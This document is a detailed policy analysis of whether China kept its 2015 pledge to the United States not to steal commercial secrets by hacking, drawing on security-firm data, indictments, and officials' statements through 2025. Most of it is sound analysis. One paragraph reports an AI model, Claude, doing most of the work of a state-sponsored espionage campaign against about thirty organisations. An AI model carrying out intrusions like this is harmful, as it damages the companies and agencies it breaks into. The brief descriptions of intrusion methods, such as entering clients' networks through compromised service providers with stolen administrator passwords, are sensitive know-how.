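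Some of the spying on companies continued unchanged. One group that FireEye tracked broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, using the same tools throughout. A thorough clean-up should have ended these break-ins. Scott Harold of RAND told The Cipher Brief that China might have redirected its economic espionage to other countries' firms, which an American count would tend to miss.

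Chua separately argues against the idea that Chinese hackers were just hiding their activity better. Analysts had predicted that the hackers would become more sophisticated, but Symantec found in 2016 that a group called APT3 or Buckeye was still using its old tools after it shifted from American targets to Hong Kong. This shows that one group had not improved, but it is weak evidence about hackers in general, because researchers can describe only the ones they catch, and those are likely to be the ones still using familiar tools.

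Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thinks some of the earlier hacking that looked commercial had another purpose. He told MIT Technology Review that Chinese hackers used to copy everything they could reach and sort through it later, so a unit looking for solar technology with military uses would also pick up price lists. When the unit began to choose its files more carefully, outsiders saw less commercial theft, although the purpose of the spying had not changed. Austin noted that some 400 Chinese firms could have been the exporters who supposedly benefited from the files stolen from SolarWorld, which makes it hard to say whom the theft was for.

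His theory explains the SolarWorld hack better than it explains the PLA's hacking as a whole. The Strategist cites a US government finding that in 2012 the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies, to strengthen its position in negotiations. That theft was deliberate and done at a company's request.

### Which hackers went quiet

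The explanation that work moved to the MSS matters most for judging the pledge, because it would mean that the Chinese state kept doing what Xi had promised it would not do. FireEye's study cannot be used to test this explanation, because the published report does not identify which of the 72 groups belonged to the PLA and which to the MSS.

FireEye said it had seen no sign of a coordinated shift in how the groups operated. This does not rule out a central order, including an order to hand over the work, because the remark concerned groups still active in 2016. Hackers who had obeyed an order to stop would not have been among them.

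Before FireEye's figures existed, Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, set out possible explanations in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* (2015). The PLA might be leaving economic espionage for good, or it might only be stopping its soldiers from freelancing, much as Jiang Zemin had ordered it out of most commercial business in 1998. In the second case, Mattis expected a slow decline in hacking, as nervous junior officers referred more decisions to their superiors, and more focused attacks on Western industries with military uses.

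In his worst-case scenario, Beijing had decided that the army was too exposed to keep helping Chinese companies and had given the job to the MSS. The ministry had avoided publicity through better technique. It could also hire contractors, deny involvement in their work, and use them as scapegoats if a foreign government demanded arrests. Under this scenario, the pledge was "a hollow one".

There is fairly good evidence that at least some commercial hacking moved from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to China's civilian intelligence agencies. In November 2015, the Washington Post reported that the PLA had scaled back its hacking, but that some officials and private analysts saw the Ministry of State Security continuing "significant commercial espionage operations" (Benton Institute, *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*). In February 2016, CrowdStrike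 reported that China's civilian security agencies had targeted foreign healthcare and technology firms to benefit the Chinese economy, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In June, American intelligence officials told the New York Times that much of the hacking had moved from the PLA to the intelligence agencies, which could claim to be stealing national-security secrets (China Digital Times, 2016).

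Later accounts support this. In 2018, after the Justice Department charged ten Chinese nationals in a case centred on the MSS, Alperovitch said that the ministry's hackers "were always better technically than the PLA" (CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*). Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told a Senate committee of a notable shift from military institutions to commercial contractors working for the MSS at about the time Xi was reforming the security services.

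The public evidence does not show whether anyone in Beijing decided to move commercial theft from the PLA to the MSS. By Alperovitch's account, the MSS was already breaking into companies before 2015, so it may have carried on while the PLA withdrew. If Xi ordered the transfer, he planned to break his word. Otherwise, he restrained the PLA but either failed to restrain the MSS or did not try.

In both cases FireEye's count would exaggerate how much the theft had shrunk, because it counts a careless break-in that yields nothing the same as the theft of a company's most valuable design. If the PLA stopped many careless intrusions and the MSS continued a few careful ones, visible intrusions could fall by 90 percent while the value of what China took fell by much less. Still, the American companies that the PLA left alone were better off, and Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia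 University, thought the new approach was "much less escalatory" than the old one. James Lewis thought the loss to China was small for the country but "huge" for the individual companies and army units that had relied on the theft.

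## How could anyone tell whether the pledge was kept?

Nobody could tell for certain whether China was keeping the 2015 pledge, because the two governments had never agreed what would count as breaking it. People judged compliance by the intrusions that American companies and their security firms found on the companies' networks. That evidence showed that Chinese hackers were breaking in less often. But the pledge forbade theft only for certain purposes, and the evidence rarely showed why hackers had taken a particular file.

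### What the two governments left unsettled

When two countries agree to cut their missiles, they usually declare how many they have, define what counts as a missile and let inspectors visit the bases. The United States and China did none of this for hacking. China could hardly have declared a starting level, since it denied ever stealing commercial secrets. The two sides also did not say whether one theft by one unit would break the pledge or whether only a sustained campaign would.

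The two governments did not settle which intrusions counted as violations. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND study by Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016), suggests that China could argue that Washington had no grounds for complaint until it found a theft that began after the pledge. Hackers often stay in a network for months, so that argument would have excused many of the intrusions American companies were finding in late 2015.

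That November, Mussington asked what to make of an agreement "in which neither side seeks to verify its tenets". He considered whether the governments had a private understanding about compliance and were keeping quiet to avoid quarrels over particular cases, but he saw little reason to think so. He wanted an explicit framework for detecting and documenting breaches. It would track whether hackers changed their behaviour after the agreement. It would also track changes to the covert infrastructure they attacked from, because these might reveal preparations for new thefts. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange data, and the governments would have a set way to discuss companies' losses, possible redress, and old intrusions that Beijing had not yet stopped.

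This is more a list of what a framework should achieve than a design for one. Mussington did not explain how investigators would establish what a theft was for, or why China would agree to help them. He did foresee that, without a framework, private companies that sell information about hackers might be able to document a baseline. FireEye, one such company, published its count of intrusions seven months later.

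### From an intrusion to an accusation

To accuse China of breaking the pledge, someone had to find an intrusion, link it to a known group of hackers, link the group to the Chinese state, and show that the theft was meant to help companies. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a volume by American and Chinese scholars, describes a similar sequence for cyberattacks in general, but stresses that investigators go back and forth between steps, since a likely motive can suggest a culprit and vice versa.

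Intrusions are hard to identify because a strange event on a network may instead be a technical fault or an employee's mistake, and even a long investigation may not determine the cause. Companies also tend to keep break-ins quiet. In October 2015, CrowdStrike reported that Chinese hackers had targeted seven American firms since the pledge, but it did not name them, citing client confidentiality (Dilanian, 2015, *Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue, despite cyberagreement*), so outsiders could not check the cases.

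Hackers reuse tools and servers from one victim to the next, so investigators can link an intrusion to a group by comparing it with earlier intrusions. CrowdStrike blamed some of the October attempts on a group it called Deep Panda, which security firms had traced to China from clues much like those FireEye used. This method works less well when hackers take precautions. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, together with the NSA and the FBI, has described Chinese state hackers who keep changing their rented servers and use attack tools that anyone can download or buy. Some hackers also plant clues that point to somebody else.

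Investigators usually link a hacking group to a government by looking at the group's whole list of victims. *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) gives the example of hackers who target Southeast Asian legislatures, Chinese dissidents in California and sensitive information held by the US government. Few sponsors other than Beijing would want all three. But a list of victims cannot show who approved a particular operation. Investigators often need secret intelligence to establish that, and governments are reluctant to publish it.

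Contractors make this link weaker. In the volume by Levite and colleagues, Fan Yang, a Chinese law scholar, explains that international courts have used two tests for when a state is responsible for people outside its own organs. The stricter test requires "effective control". The looser one requires "overall control" and applies only to organised groups with a hierarchy. The pledge instead referred to theft that a government "knowingly" supports. That is probably easier to prove than control, but nobody had defined it. In the same volume, Ariel Levite and June Lee suggest judging by the kind of state involved. If a government watches its population closely and still ignores repeated warnings about hackers on its territory, it is probably at least tolerating them. This inference is reasonable, but tolerating a theft may not amount to supporting it.

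Intent is the hardest thing to establish. Porter, who worked for FireEye, wrote that analysts disagreed far more about an intrusion's purpose than about which country had sponsored it. Sometimes they did not know what data the hackers had taken and had to guess the purpose from the choice of victim. Identifying the group did not necessarily reveal its purpose. CrowdStrike had watched Deep Panda break into national-security targets for years, so when the group appeared in a technology company's network, it could have been there for commercial or national-security spying.

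Conclusive proof would have to come from whoever used the stolen file. In an example from the blog emptywheel, hackers steal data on a new drug. Investigators might have to wait several years for a Chinese copy to go on sale, then show that its maker had used the hacked files rather than material an employee had carried out of the building. That could require spying inside the Chinese company. Even the 2014 indictment of the PLA officers, which drew on years of evidence, did not allege that the army had given any company the data underlying the economic espionage charge.

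American intelligence chiefs could not settle the question in public either. In his February 2016 threat assessment, James Clapper said that private experts had seen limited Chinese activity but had verified neither state sponsorship nor commercial use of the stolen data (quoted in Schneier, 2016, *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*). In April Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, the US electronic spy agency, told senators that hackers were still targeting American companies, but that it was unclear whether the results were "then in turn shared with the Chinese private industry" (*US military cyber head questions Beijing's spying activities*, 2016). The Washington Times (2016) quotes him as saying that the "jury is still out" on whether China had broken its promise. He may have known more than he could say. But if the head of the NSA could not publicly answer the question more than six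 months after the pledge, a security firm was unlikely to do better.

### Porter's case for the security firms

Porter thought that critics who focused on these difficulties had overlooked the security firms, which gave both governments public evidence that China was making progress. The firms could not resolve every suspicious intrusion, but they could show the overall trend. Without this evidence, he argued, "ambiguous outlier incidents" could easily have dominated the American debate. He pointed out that countries in arms control treaties routinely accuse each other of violations without abandoning the treaty.

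Porter also offered evidence that bears more directly on commercial theft than FireEye's overall count. Two of his colleagues had studied Chinese hacking of Western biotechnology, drug and farming companies involved in genetic research, and found a "dramatic decrease" after September 2015. Genetic testing was a priority in China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which suggests that the hackers had not simply lost interest in the subject. However, Porter did not give the study's numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the decrease was or when it began.

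His account of how the firms steadied the American debate has a timing problem. CrowdStrike's report in October 2015, the incident most likely to dominate that debate, came eight months before FireEye published its figures. FireEye did call CrowdStrike's conclusion premature at the time, which may have helped. But the administration had just negotiated the pledge and had its own reasons not to declare it broken. An official who spoke to Dilanian neither disputed nor endorsed CrowdStrike's findings, and said only that the United States would keep pressing China to honour its commitments. The trend data probably did more to calm the debate from mid-2016.

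Porter's own list of what continued includes "the growing collection of business intelligence probably to aid Chinese competitors during negotiations". The pledge covered "confidential business information" as well as technology, so if a Chinese agency was collecting such material from hacked companies for their competitors, it was breaking the pledge. Porter still counted the agreement a success, partly because FireEye had not seen anyone steal "unambiguously civilian technology", which is a narrower test than the one the presidents had agreed to.

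He wanted the firms to inform governments, not to act as judges. Governments would decide whether to accuse anyone, weighing diplomatic and legal considerations as well as the evidence. A friendly country might get away with industrial espionage that would lead to an indictment if an unfriendly one did it.

### Were the firms good witnesses?

The security firms reporting on the hackers also sold protection against them, but this did not give them all the same incentive. In November 2015 FireEye missed its sales forecast and its shares fell 23% in a day. Its chief executive partly blamed the change in Chinese policy (Hackett, 2015, *Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Blames Tanking Stock On U.S.-China Hacking Deal*). One analyst instead blamed FireEye's products and management. FireEye therefore had some reason to say that hacking had fallen, since this would help explain its poor sales.

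CrowdStrike had the opposite incentive. Its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, told Fortune that some customers thought the deal meant they could worry less about Chinese hackers, and that the company published its October report to correct them. On the day of the pledge, CrowdStrike had already published *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement: Trust, but Verify* (2015), which promised to keep customers informed about Chinese hackers and ends with an offer of a free trial. In *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, Carr (2015) blamed Alperovitch's report for stirring up controversy about a government that might well be keeping its word.

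The security firms competed, so readers could at least compare their claims. CrowdStrike later agreed that Chinese economic espionage had declined, which is stronger evidence than its first report because it went against the company's sales pitch.

Porter defended FireEye's coverage by noting that its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500 and that it had devices in more than 67 countries. He admitted that it could have missed some thefts, including those from American companies' subsidiaries and partners abroad. But he thought some firm or victim would almost certainly have noticed if theft had continued at its earlier volume. His argument is convincing about the volume, but it does much less to rule out a few careful thefts, because a careful spy would choose victims like a small supplier with one valuable design and no security contract.

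The firms were also mostly American and close to their government. CrowdStrike employed former FBI and NSA specialists, and Meyers told senators in 2024 that it defended many parts of the federal government. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese editor of the volume on attribution, writes that Chinese observers believe security firms usually exaggerate threats to sell their services. FireEye's 2016 study does not fit that suspicion, because its findings were favorable to Beijing. Being based in America probably had more effect on what the firms looked at, since they watched for Chinese hackers in Western networks and not for American hackers in Chinese ones.

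Companies had no formal part in the agreement. The Cipher Brief noted that industry apparently was not represented at the 2015 talks, although companies were the victims of the hacking and held most of the evidence.

### What could Beijing check?

China had far less evidence to judge by. In May 2015, Harold and his co-authors interviewed Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing about a different idea, a promise by both countries not to attack or spy on each other's critical infrastructure. Many liked it, but attribution was the main obstacle. The Americans believed they could catch China cheating, while the Chinese believed they could not catch the United States. Harold and his co-authors thought this was realistic, because American hackers hid their work better and Chinese defenders were worse at noticing and tracing intrusions.

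Beijing complained that many of the hijacked computers attacking its networks were in the United States, but it offered no evidence that the American government had carried out specific intrusions. China's security industry was only starting to develop, though Beijing could have hired Israeli or Russian companies, according to RAND. China's best evidence about American spying had come from Edward Snowden, and it could not count on another such leak. Even a perfect record of NSA intrusions would not have shown whether American companies received the stolen information.

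The imbalance mattered less for this pledge than it might have, because the United States had promised only what it said it was already doing. But it meant that almost all public accusations of breaking the pledge came from the American side. Fan Yang warns that a state constantly accused on thin evidence will grow resentful. China has maintained since 2015 that a state must substantiate its accusations, while the United States holds that international law does not require it to disclose its evidence.

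The RAND study suggested that Washington could teach China some of its attribution methods if China accepted common standards of evidence and prosecuted the hackers those methods identified. It compared this to American efforts to get other nuclear powers to fit their weapons with locks against unauthorised use. The Chinese interviewees reacted favourably. The study also considered a joint body to investigate complaints, but noted that its Chinese members would not be free to find against their own government and that nearly all its cases might concern China. Teaching attribution would probably also help Chinese hackers avoid it, which the study considered a modest loss because China denied everything anyway. The published results of the later cyber dialogues included no such exchange.

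### Evidence on the victim's own network

The United States could monitor the pledge because the forbidden hacking took place on American networks. A country that secretly builds missiles does so on its own territory, so others need satellites or inspectors to find out. A hacker has to enter the victim's network, and may leave malicious software, login records and unusual traffic there. American companies could look for these traces without China's permission, and there were no inspectors for China to expel. The companies did not have to catch every intrusion because, as Harold and his co-authors point out, it is enough to catch some and have little doubt about who was responsible.

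A victim can trace a stolen file only until it leaves the network, and can't see whether an intelligence officer in China then keeps it or gives it to a manufacturer. Observers therefore tended to ask whether Chinese hacking had declined, which they could partly measure, instead of whether China was stealing for its companies. The amount of hacking was a useful guide while it was falling steeply, but a government could cut its hacking by 90 percent and still break the pledge with the rest. The basic method has changed little since. In its 2026 report on threats to technology companies, CrowdStrike still relied on "observed targeting patterns" and wrote that Chinese operations "appear to be driven by" an interest in technology and intellectual property.

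By 2018 American officials disagreed about whether China had kept the pledge. That spring the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that China had violated the agreement. In July the State Department would say only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence, according to Mitchell. Christopher Painter, the department's former cyber coordinator, said the report did not clearly show a violation. Its only specific example from after the pledge was the 2017 indictment over hacking by a Chinese technology company, and Painter wanted to know whether the state had acted or only people "associated" with it. James Lewis, the cyber policy specialist, said most people thought the deal was holding. An industry source told Mitchell that the observable theft had "decreased but not gone away", which could be cited as proof either that the pledge was working or that China had broken it.

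## When did the theft resume, and on what scale?

Chinese commercial hacking never entirely stopped, so there is no single date when it resumed. Prosecutors say a Chinese hacker was stealing trade secrets from an American company's network in January 2016, less than four months after the 2015 pledge. American officials date a wider resurgence to about the end of 2017, and in November 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China was violating the agreement. Nobody has published a usable figure for how much theft there was by then, or since. China probably broke its promise, but much of the hacking that the United States has charged either came before the promise or falls outside its terms.

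### When the charged hacking took place

Between November 2017 and December 2018 the Justice Department announced three large cases of commercial hacking from China. Much of the hacking was old, because such investigations take years, but the timing of the announcements made it look like a new wave of theft.

The case against three men from the Guangzhou company Boyusec, which China had ignored when American officials raised it privately, covers thefts from three companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* (2017), the hackers got into the email server of Moody's Analytics in about 2011. They set up a rule that forwarded a prominent employee's messages to them, and were still reading those messages in 2014. They took about 407 gigabytes of business data from Siemens in 2015. The department gives no month,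 so that theft may have come before or after the pledge. (Siemens is German, but nothing in the pledge limits it to American victims.)

Only the theft from Trimble clearly came after the agreement. Trimble was developing satellite positioning technology to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. Prosecutors say the hackers took at least 275 megabytes between December 2015 and March 2016, including hundreds of files that could have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research. This was less than a thousandth of what they took from Siemens, but it is the only one of the three hauls that the department describes as containing trade secrets. The theft also happened when visible hacking was near its lowest level. FireEye described a group gathering files on navigation software at an unnamed American technology company in that period, which may have been the same break-in.

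The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) points out that prosecutors stressed the Trimble technology had no military applications. China could therefore hardly call the theft security work. The state's role is less clear, because the indictment does not mention the Chinese government and the trade-secret charge does not require any link to it. Researchers believed Boyusec worked for the MSS. If the MSS ordered the Trimble theft, or knew about it and supported it, China broke the pledge within months of making it.

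The jet-engine case of October 2018 offers much stronger evidence of the state's role, but the hacking happened too early to show that theft resumed after the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes an operation run by officers of the MSS's branch in Jiangsu province. They wanted the technology behind an airliner engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American company. At the time, a Chinese state-owned aerospace company was trying to build a comparable engine.

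An employee in the French company's Suzhou office infected a company computer with malware that one of the officers had supplied. When foreign police told the company about the malware, the office's head of IT and security tipped off the conspirators.

The hacking ran from January 2010 to May 2015, when a parts maker in Oregon found the malware and removed it, four months before the pledge. Had it happened after the pledge, it would have been close to a textbook breach, with state officers hacking networks for industrial secrets and an obvious company to benefit. The department said this was its third case since September involving the Jiangsu branch. The other two concerned an intelligence officer accused of trying to steal jet-engine secrets and a US Army recruit accused of working as an agent, and the department described neither as hacking. China's foreign ministry called the jet-engine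 charges a fabrication.

### Break-ins through service providers

The hacking alleged in a case announced in December 2018 began before the pledge and continued after it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* (2018) names Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong as members of a group that security firms call APT10. They worked for a company in Tianjin, and prosecutors say they acted in association with the ministry's local branch.

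From about 2014 into 2018, the group broke into managed service providers, the firms that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. The hackers planted malware disguised as ordinary system files on a provider's computers, used it to steal administrators' passwords, and then logged in to its clients' networks with those passwords. They packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives and moved the archives through other clients' networks before sending them out. The victims were in at least twelve countries and included a global bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a car-parts supplier.

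Rosenstein (2018), in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, quoted the pledge's wording on competitive advantage and said that the alleged hacking "violates the commitment that China made". He pointed out that many of the companies Chinese defendants had recently targeted were in industries that China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had singled out for development.

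That is a reasonable inference, but it rests on the choice of victims. Rosenstein said the group had given China's intelligence service "access to sensitive business information", but he did not identify any other recipient, such as a Chinese company. It is also unclear from the announcement which service-provider victims the group hacked before September 2015 and which after. The group took the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, so it clearly did some national-security espionage too. There is no proof that the APT10 hacks were meant to benefit a company, or that the state was involved in the Trimble case.

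### The dispute in 2018

The US Trade Representative's March 2018 finding came from an investigation under Section 301, the part of American trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. According to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, the report found that China "continues its policy and practice, spanning more than a decade" of hacking American firms for their secrets. But most of the thefts the report described in detail, including those from SolarWorld and Westinghouse, happened before 2015. Its only specific later case was Boyusec.

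The report also relied on a US intelligence assessment, quoted in The Strategist, that Chinese state hackers were still supporting the country's "S&T advancement, military modernization, and economic development". This wording groups spying that the pledge allows with theft that it may forbid. The trade officials warned that public information covered only a fraction of the hacking. That is surely true, but readers cannot tell from it what the secret part contains. An update in November 2018 repeated the finding, citing newer reports by security firms.

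The trade officials had to show that Chinese practices harmed American business. A theft from 2012 could help them do that, even though it could not show that China had broken a promise made in 2015.

That July, James Lewis said most people thought the deal was holding, and Mitchell noted that Washington had not publicly used any of the tools connected with the agreement to signal a breach. Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, adds that Lewis watched the PLA for a sign that the agreement had broken down. This was a natural test for someone who remembered the hacking before 2014, but it would miss theft by the MSS and its contractors, to whom all the 2017 and 2018 cases pointed.

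Four months later Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity adviser at the NSA, said the opposite. Asked on 8 November whether China was violating the agreement, he answered, "We think they are," according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* He thought China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal, but he also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement and that compliance was not a black-and-white question. In MeriTalk's *Joyce*, he said he did not know "that a switch was flipped", only that China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year.

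Joyce's dating fits the complaints about "backsliding" that American officials and scholars had made to their Chinese counterparts a year earlier, in November 2017. If Joyce was right, the deal was already eroding when Lewis said it was holding. The two may have differed mostly because Joyce had access to secret intelligence and Lewis was speaking as an outside expert.

Still, the examples that accompanied Joyce's accusation do little to prove it. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* (2018) reports that he described theft attempts by people based in China, and only "sometimes" by the Chinese government. The pledge covers private hackers only if the state knowingly supports them. Joyce also mentioned attempts to break into the American energy grid, which may not have involved trade secrets. The article cites new charges against a state-owned company over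 the chipmaker Micron's technology, but prosecutors accused former employees of carrying the files out, and a judge acquitted the company in 2024.

Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the day after Joyce's remarks that the accusations "lack factual basis". She did not address what would count as a breach.

### What had changed since 2015

By 2018 the public cases mostly involved the MSS and small private firms working for it, not the PLA. The Strategist described clearer priorities and more skill in choosing targets. The wording of the pledge may have encouraged the use of contractors. It forbids a government only from "knowingly" supporting theft, and a ministry that hires a company and asks few questions can deny knowledge more easily than an army that orders the theft itself.

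However, the indictments also show that these methods predate the pledge. The Jiangsu officers were directing hackers in 2010, Boyusec's men were reading stolen email by 2011, and APT10 began attacking service providers in about 2014. The pledge therefore probably did not create the MSS's system of contractors.

Hackers could reach more victims through fewer targets by attacking IT service providers. A hacker who controls one provider can use valid passwords to enter the networks of dozens of its clients, and each client sees activity that looks like its own IT supplier at work. The Strategist cites an estimate that APT10's campaign gave it access to the networks of potentially thousands of organisations. Some of that access was probably most useful for ordinary spying, but some of the intrusions hit industries favoured in China's five-year plan or seemed designed to help Chinese companies.

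### Later cases, up to 2026

In July 2020 the Justice Department charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi with hacking technology, manufacturing, pharmaceutical and other firms over more than ten years. Prosecutors said the two had recently looked for security weaknesses at companies working on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. They allegedly worked partly for the MSS and partly for their own profit, so the pledge covers at most some of their thefts.

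A case from July 2021 comes closest to meeting every condition. Prosecutors charged three officers of the MSS's branch in Hainan province and a hacker at a front company with a campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. They said the group stole chemical formulas, genetic-sequencing technology and information that would help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad, including for high-speed railways. The accused include state officers, and at least some of the files had an obvious commercial use. The timing is again the weakness, because the campaign began four years before the pledge and the announcement did not date each theft.

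Other contractors worked mainly on political targets. Of the twelve Chinese nationals charged in March 2025, eight worked for i-Soon, a company whose alleged victims included dissidents, religious groups, news organisations and foreign ministries. The pledge does not prohibit ordinary spying on any of them.

Semiconductor companies remained a target. In July 2025 the security firm Proofpoint reported that groups it linked to the Chinese state had sent malicious emails to chip companies in Taiwan that spring. Chip designs are useful to both weapons makers and phone makers, so the choice of target does not establish whether the purpose was military or commercial.

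In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, who broke into a small number of the targets. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A theft carried out by a model is still "cyber-enabled", so the pledge applies to it as it would to a theft by a person. But Anthropic did not establish what the stolen data was for, so this campaign may have been commercial theft, ordinary spying or a mixture.

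The two Chinese campaigns that most alarmed Washington in these years fall mostly outside the pledge. The Volt Typhoon hackers apparently entered American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a war. Jen Easterly, who ran the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Fox News that China planned to "incite societal panic and deter our ability to marshal military might". That may be far more dangerous than stealing business secrets, but it gives no company an advantage. Salt Typhoon conducted national-security espionage, entering American phone companies and collecting call records and some officials' communications. Either group would break the pledge only if it also took business secrets to help companies.

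According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*, Beijing had regularly denied hacking accusations since 2013, but after Volt Typhoon was attributed to China in 2023, it also began publishing its own reports to rebut the charge.

| Case | When the hackers acted | Does the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 2011–2014 | No, too early |
| Jet engines | 2010–May 2015 | No, too early |
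| Siemens | 2015, month not given | Only if it came after 25 September and the state knowingly supported it |
| Trimble | December 2015–March 2016 | Yes, if the state knowingly supported it |
| APT10's service-provider attacks | About 2014–2018 | Yes, for later thefts meant to help companies |
| Hainan officers | 2011–2018 | Yes, for later thefts meant to help companies |
| Li and Dong | Over ten years, into 2020 | Only for later commercial thefts that the state supported |
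| Campaign using Claude | 2025 | Unclear, because the purpose is unknown |
| Volt Typhoon | Public since 2023 | Mostly no, because it prepares for disruption |
| Salt Typhoon | Public since 2024 | Mostly no, because it is spying for the state |

### How strong is the case for a breach?

The evidence is strong that Chinese hackers kept stealing commercial secrets after September 2015, and fairly strong that the MSS directed or paid some of them. There is weaker evidence that they stole to give companies an advantage, because prosecutors have usually inferred this motive from the victim's industry. In April 2018, before the APT10 and Hainan charges, The Strategist found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms, though it also called China's adherence incomplete at best. The later cases make the accusation that China broke the agreement much more convincing.

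China very probably broke the pledge by 2018, and perhaps as early as the Trimble theft. The MSS and its contractors allegedly spent years taking business files from biotechnology, mining and car-parts companies. Any single theft might have had another purpose, but it is hard to believe that none was meant to help a Chinese firm. However, no American court has tried the people accused, and China has never accepted any of the allegations.

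It is harder to say whether the breaches marked a return to theft on the old scale. A few thefts by a ministry's contractors would break the pledge but still leave American companies better off than in 2014.

### Why nobody has measured the resurgence

FireEye's 2016 study counted monthly intrusions by 72 groups, but it ended when the count was at its low point. No comparable count has been published since, so there is no continuous data on how far the hacking later rebounded.

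Repeating the study would now be difficult. A break-in at one service provider can give hackers access to many clients' networks, and it is unclear whether to count that as one intrusion or many. Clients may never notice a hacker who logs in with their supplier's real password. Hackers also share tools, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. In the jet-engine case, one of the MSS's hackers allegedly gave malware from the operation to a friend, who used it for his own attacks on a company in San Diego. A count based on malware would have wrongly attributed those attacks to the state.

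Officials and security firms have offered other numbers, but none measures the scale of the resumed theft. Rosenstein said that more than 90 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage cases over seven years involved China. That figure reflects which cases prosecutors chose to pursue, and more than half of those seven years came before the pledge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, says that China steals intellectual property "at industrial scale", a phrase that describes the theft without measuring it. CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese activity it observed rose 150 percent in 2024, but it counted every kind of espionage, and its total is not comparable with FireEye's.

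Joyce's remarks in November 2018 are the closest thing to an official comparison. He described a resurgence in attacks but said they were still dramatically fewer than before the agreement. If he was right, the resurgence had reversed only part of the earlier decline. No official has since said publicly when, or whether, Chinese commercial hacking passed its 2014 level.

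## Why did the agreement not last?

The 2015 pledge probably failed to last because China's Ministry of State Security never really stopped its commercial hacking, and because Washington never imposed the sanctions it had threatened against the Chinese companies that profited. The 2018 tariffs gave China less reason for restraint, but American officials were complaining before the tariffs began. Obama's departure fits the dates about as well as some of the other explanations, and most of the evidence that could distinguish between them is in Beijing.

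### The threat after the signing

In November 2015, John Carlin of the Justice Department warned that China could face criminal charges or sanctions if its hackers broke the agreement, according to AP's *US official* (2015). Claims Journal's *Sanctions Possible if China Cyberattacks Against U.S. Businesses Don’t Stop* (2015) quotes him as wanting to raise the costs "until the costs outweigh the benefits". Some in Congress already doubted that the administration would act. Days after the agreement, a senator complained at a Senate hearing that the administration had not penalised "a single entity" for hacking from China, despite two new executive orders.

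Christopher Painter, the State Department's former cyber coordinator, told Mitchell in July 2018 that Washington could formally notify China of violations or impose sanctions. He said it had given up nothing to get the pledge, so "our options are still on the table". Washington had publicly done neither. Painter did not call this a failure, because he was not yet convinced that the Chinese state had broken the pledge. But a formal notice would have had little downside, and it would have required Washington to state what it considered a breach, which the agreement never did.

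A clearer test came in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two members of the hacking group APT10. Bill Bishop recalls in his newsletter Sinocism that there had been talk of imposing sanctions and naming the state-owned companies that had received stolen files, but neither happened. Trump and Xi had agreed a 90-day trade truce less than three weeks earlier. Bloomberg's *Hacking Case Adds to Trump's China Campaign and Trade Deal Risks* cites two people who said Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had blocked the sanctions. A Treasury spokesman said the issues were "not related to trade". Bishop, who had heard that Mnuchin was worried about the trade talks, called this "an interesting assessment of leverage". Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that charges alone put "no economic or political pressure on China at all".

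The dates only partly support the explanation that China resumed the theft because it had stopped believing the threat of sanctions. The wider backsliding that Americans complained of in late 2017 fits, since two years had passed without sanctions. But hackers allegedly began taking files from Trimble in December 2015, only weeks after Carlin's warning. Mnuchin's decision came a year after the 2017 complaints, so it cannot have started the resurgence, though it may have prolonged it.

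### Did Washington ever use the 2015 sanctions order?

The Treasury eventually used the April 2015 order against Chinese hackers, but there is no public sign that it ever did so for trade-secret theft. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) lists the actions the department had taken since March 2024, and it took one more in March 2025.

| Date | Whom the Treasury sanctioned | For what | Legal ground |
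|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Wuhan Xiaoruizhi, an alleged MSS front company, and two employees | Hacking by the group APT31 | Harm to critical infrastructure |
| December 2024 | Sichuan Silence and one employee | Breaking into some 81,000 firewalls in 2020 | Harm to critical infrastructure |
| 3 January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group | Supporting the Flax Typhoon hackers | Harm to critical infrastructure |
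| 17 January 2025 | Sichuan Juxinhe | Taking part in Salt Typhoon | Harm to critical infrastructure |
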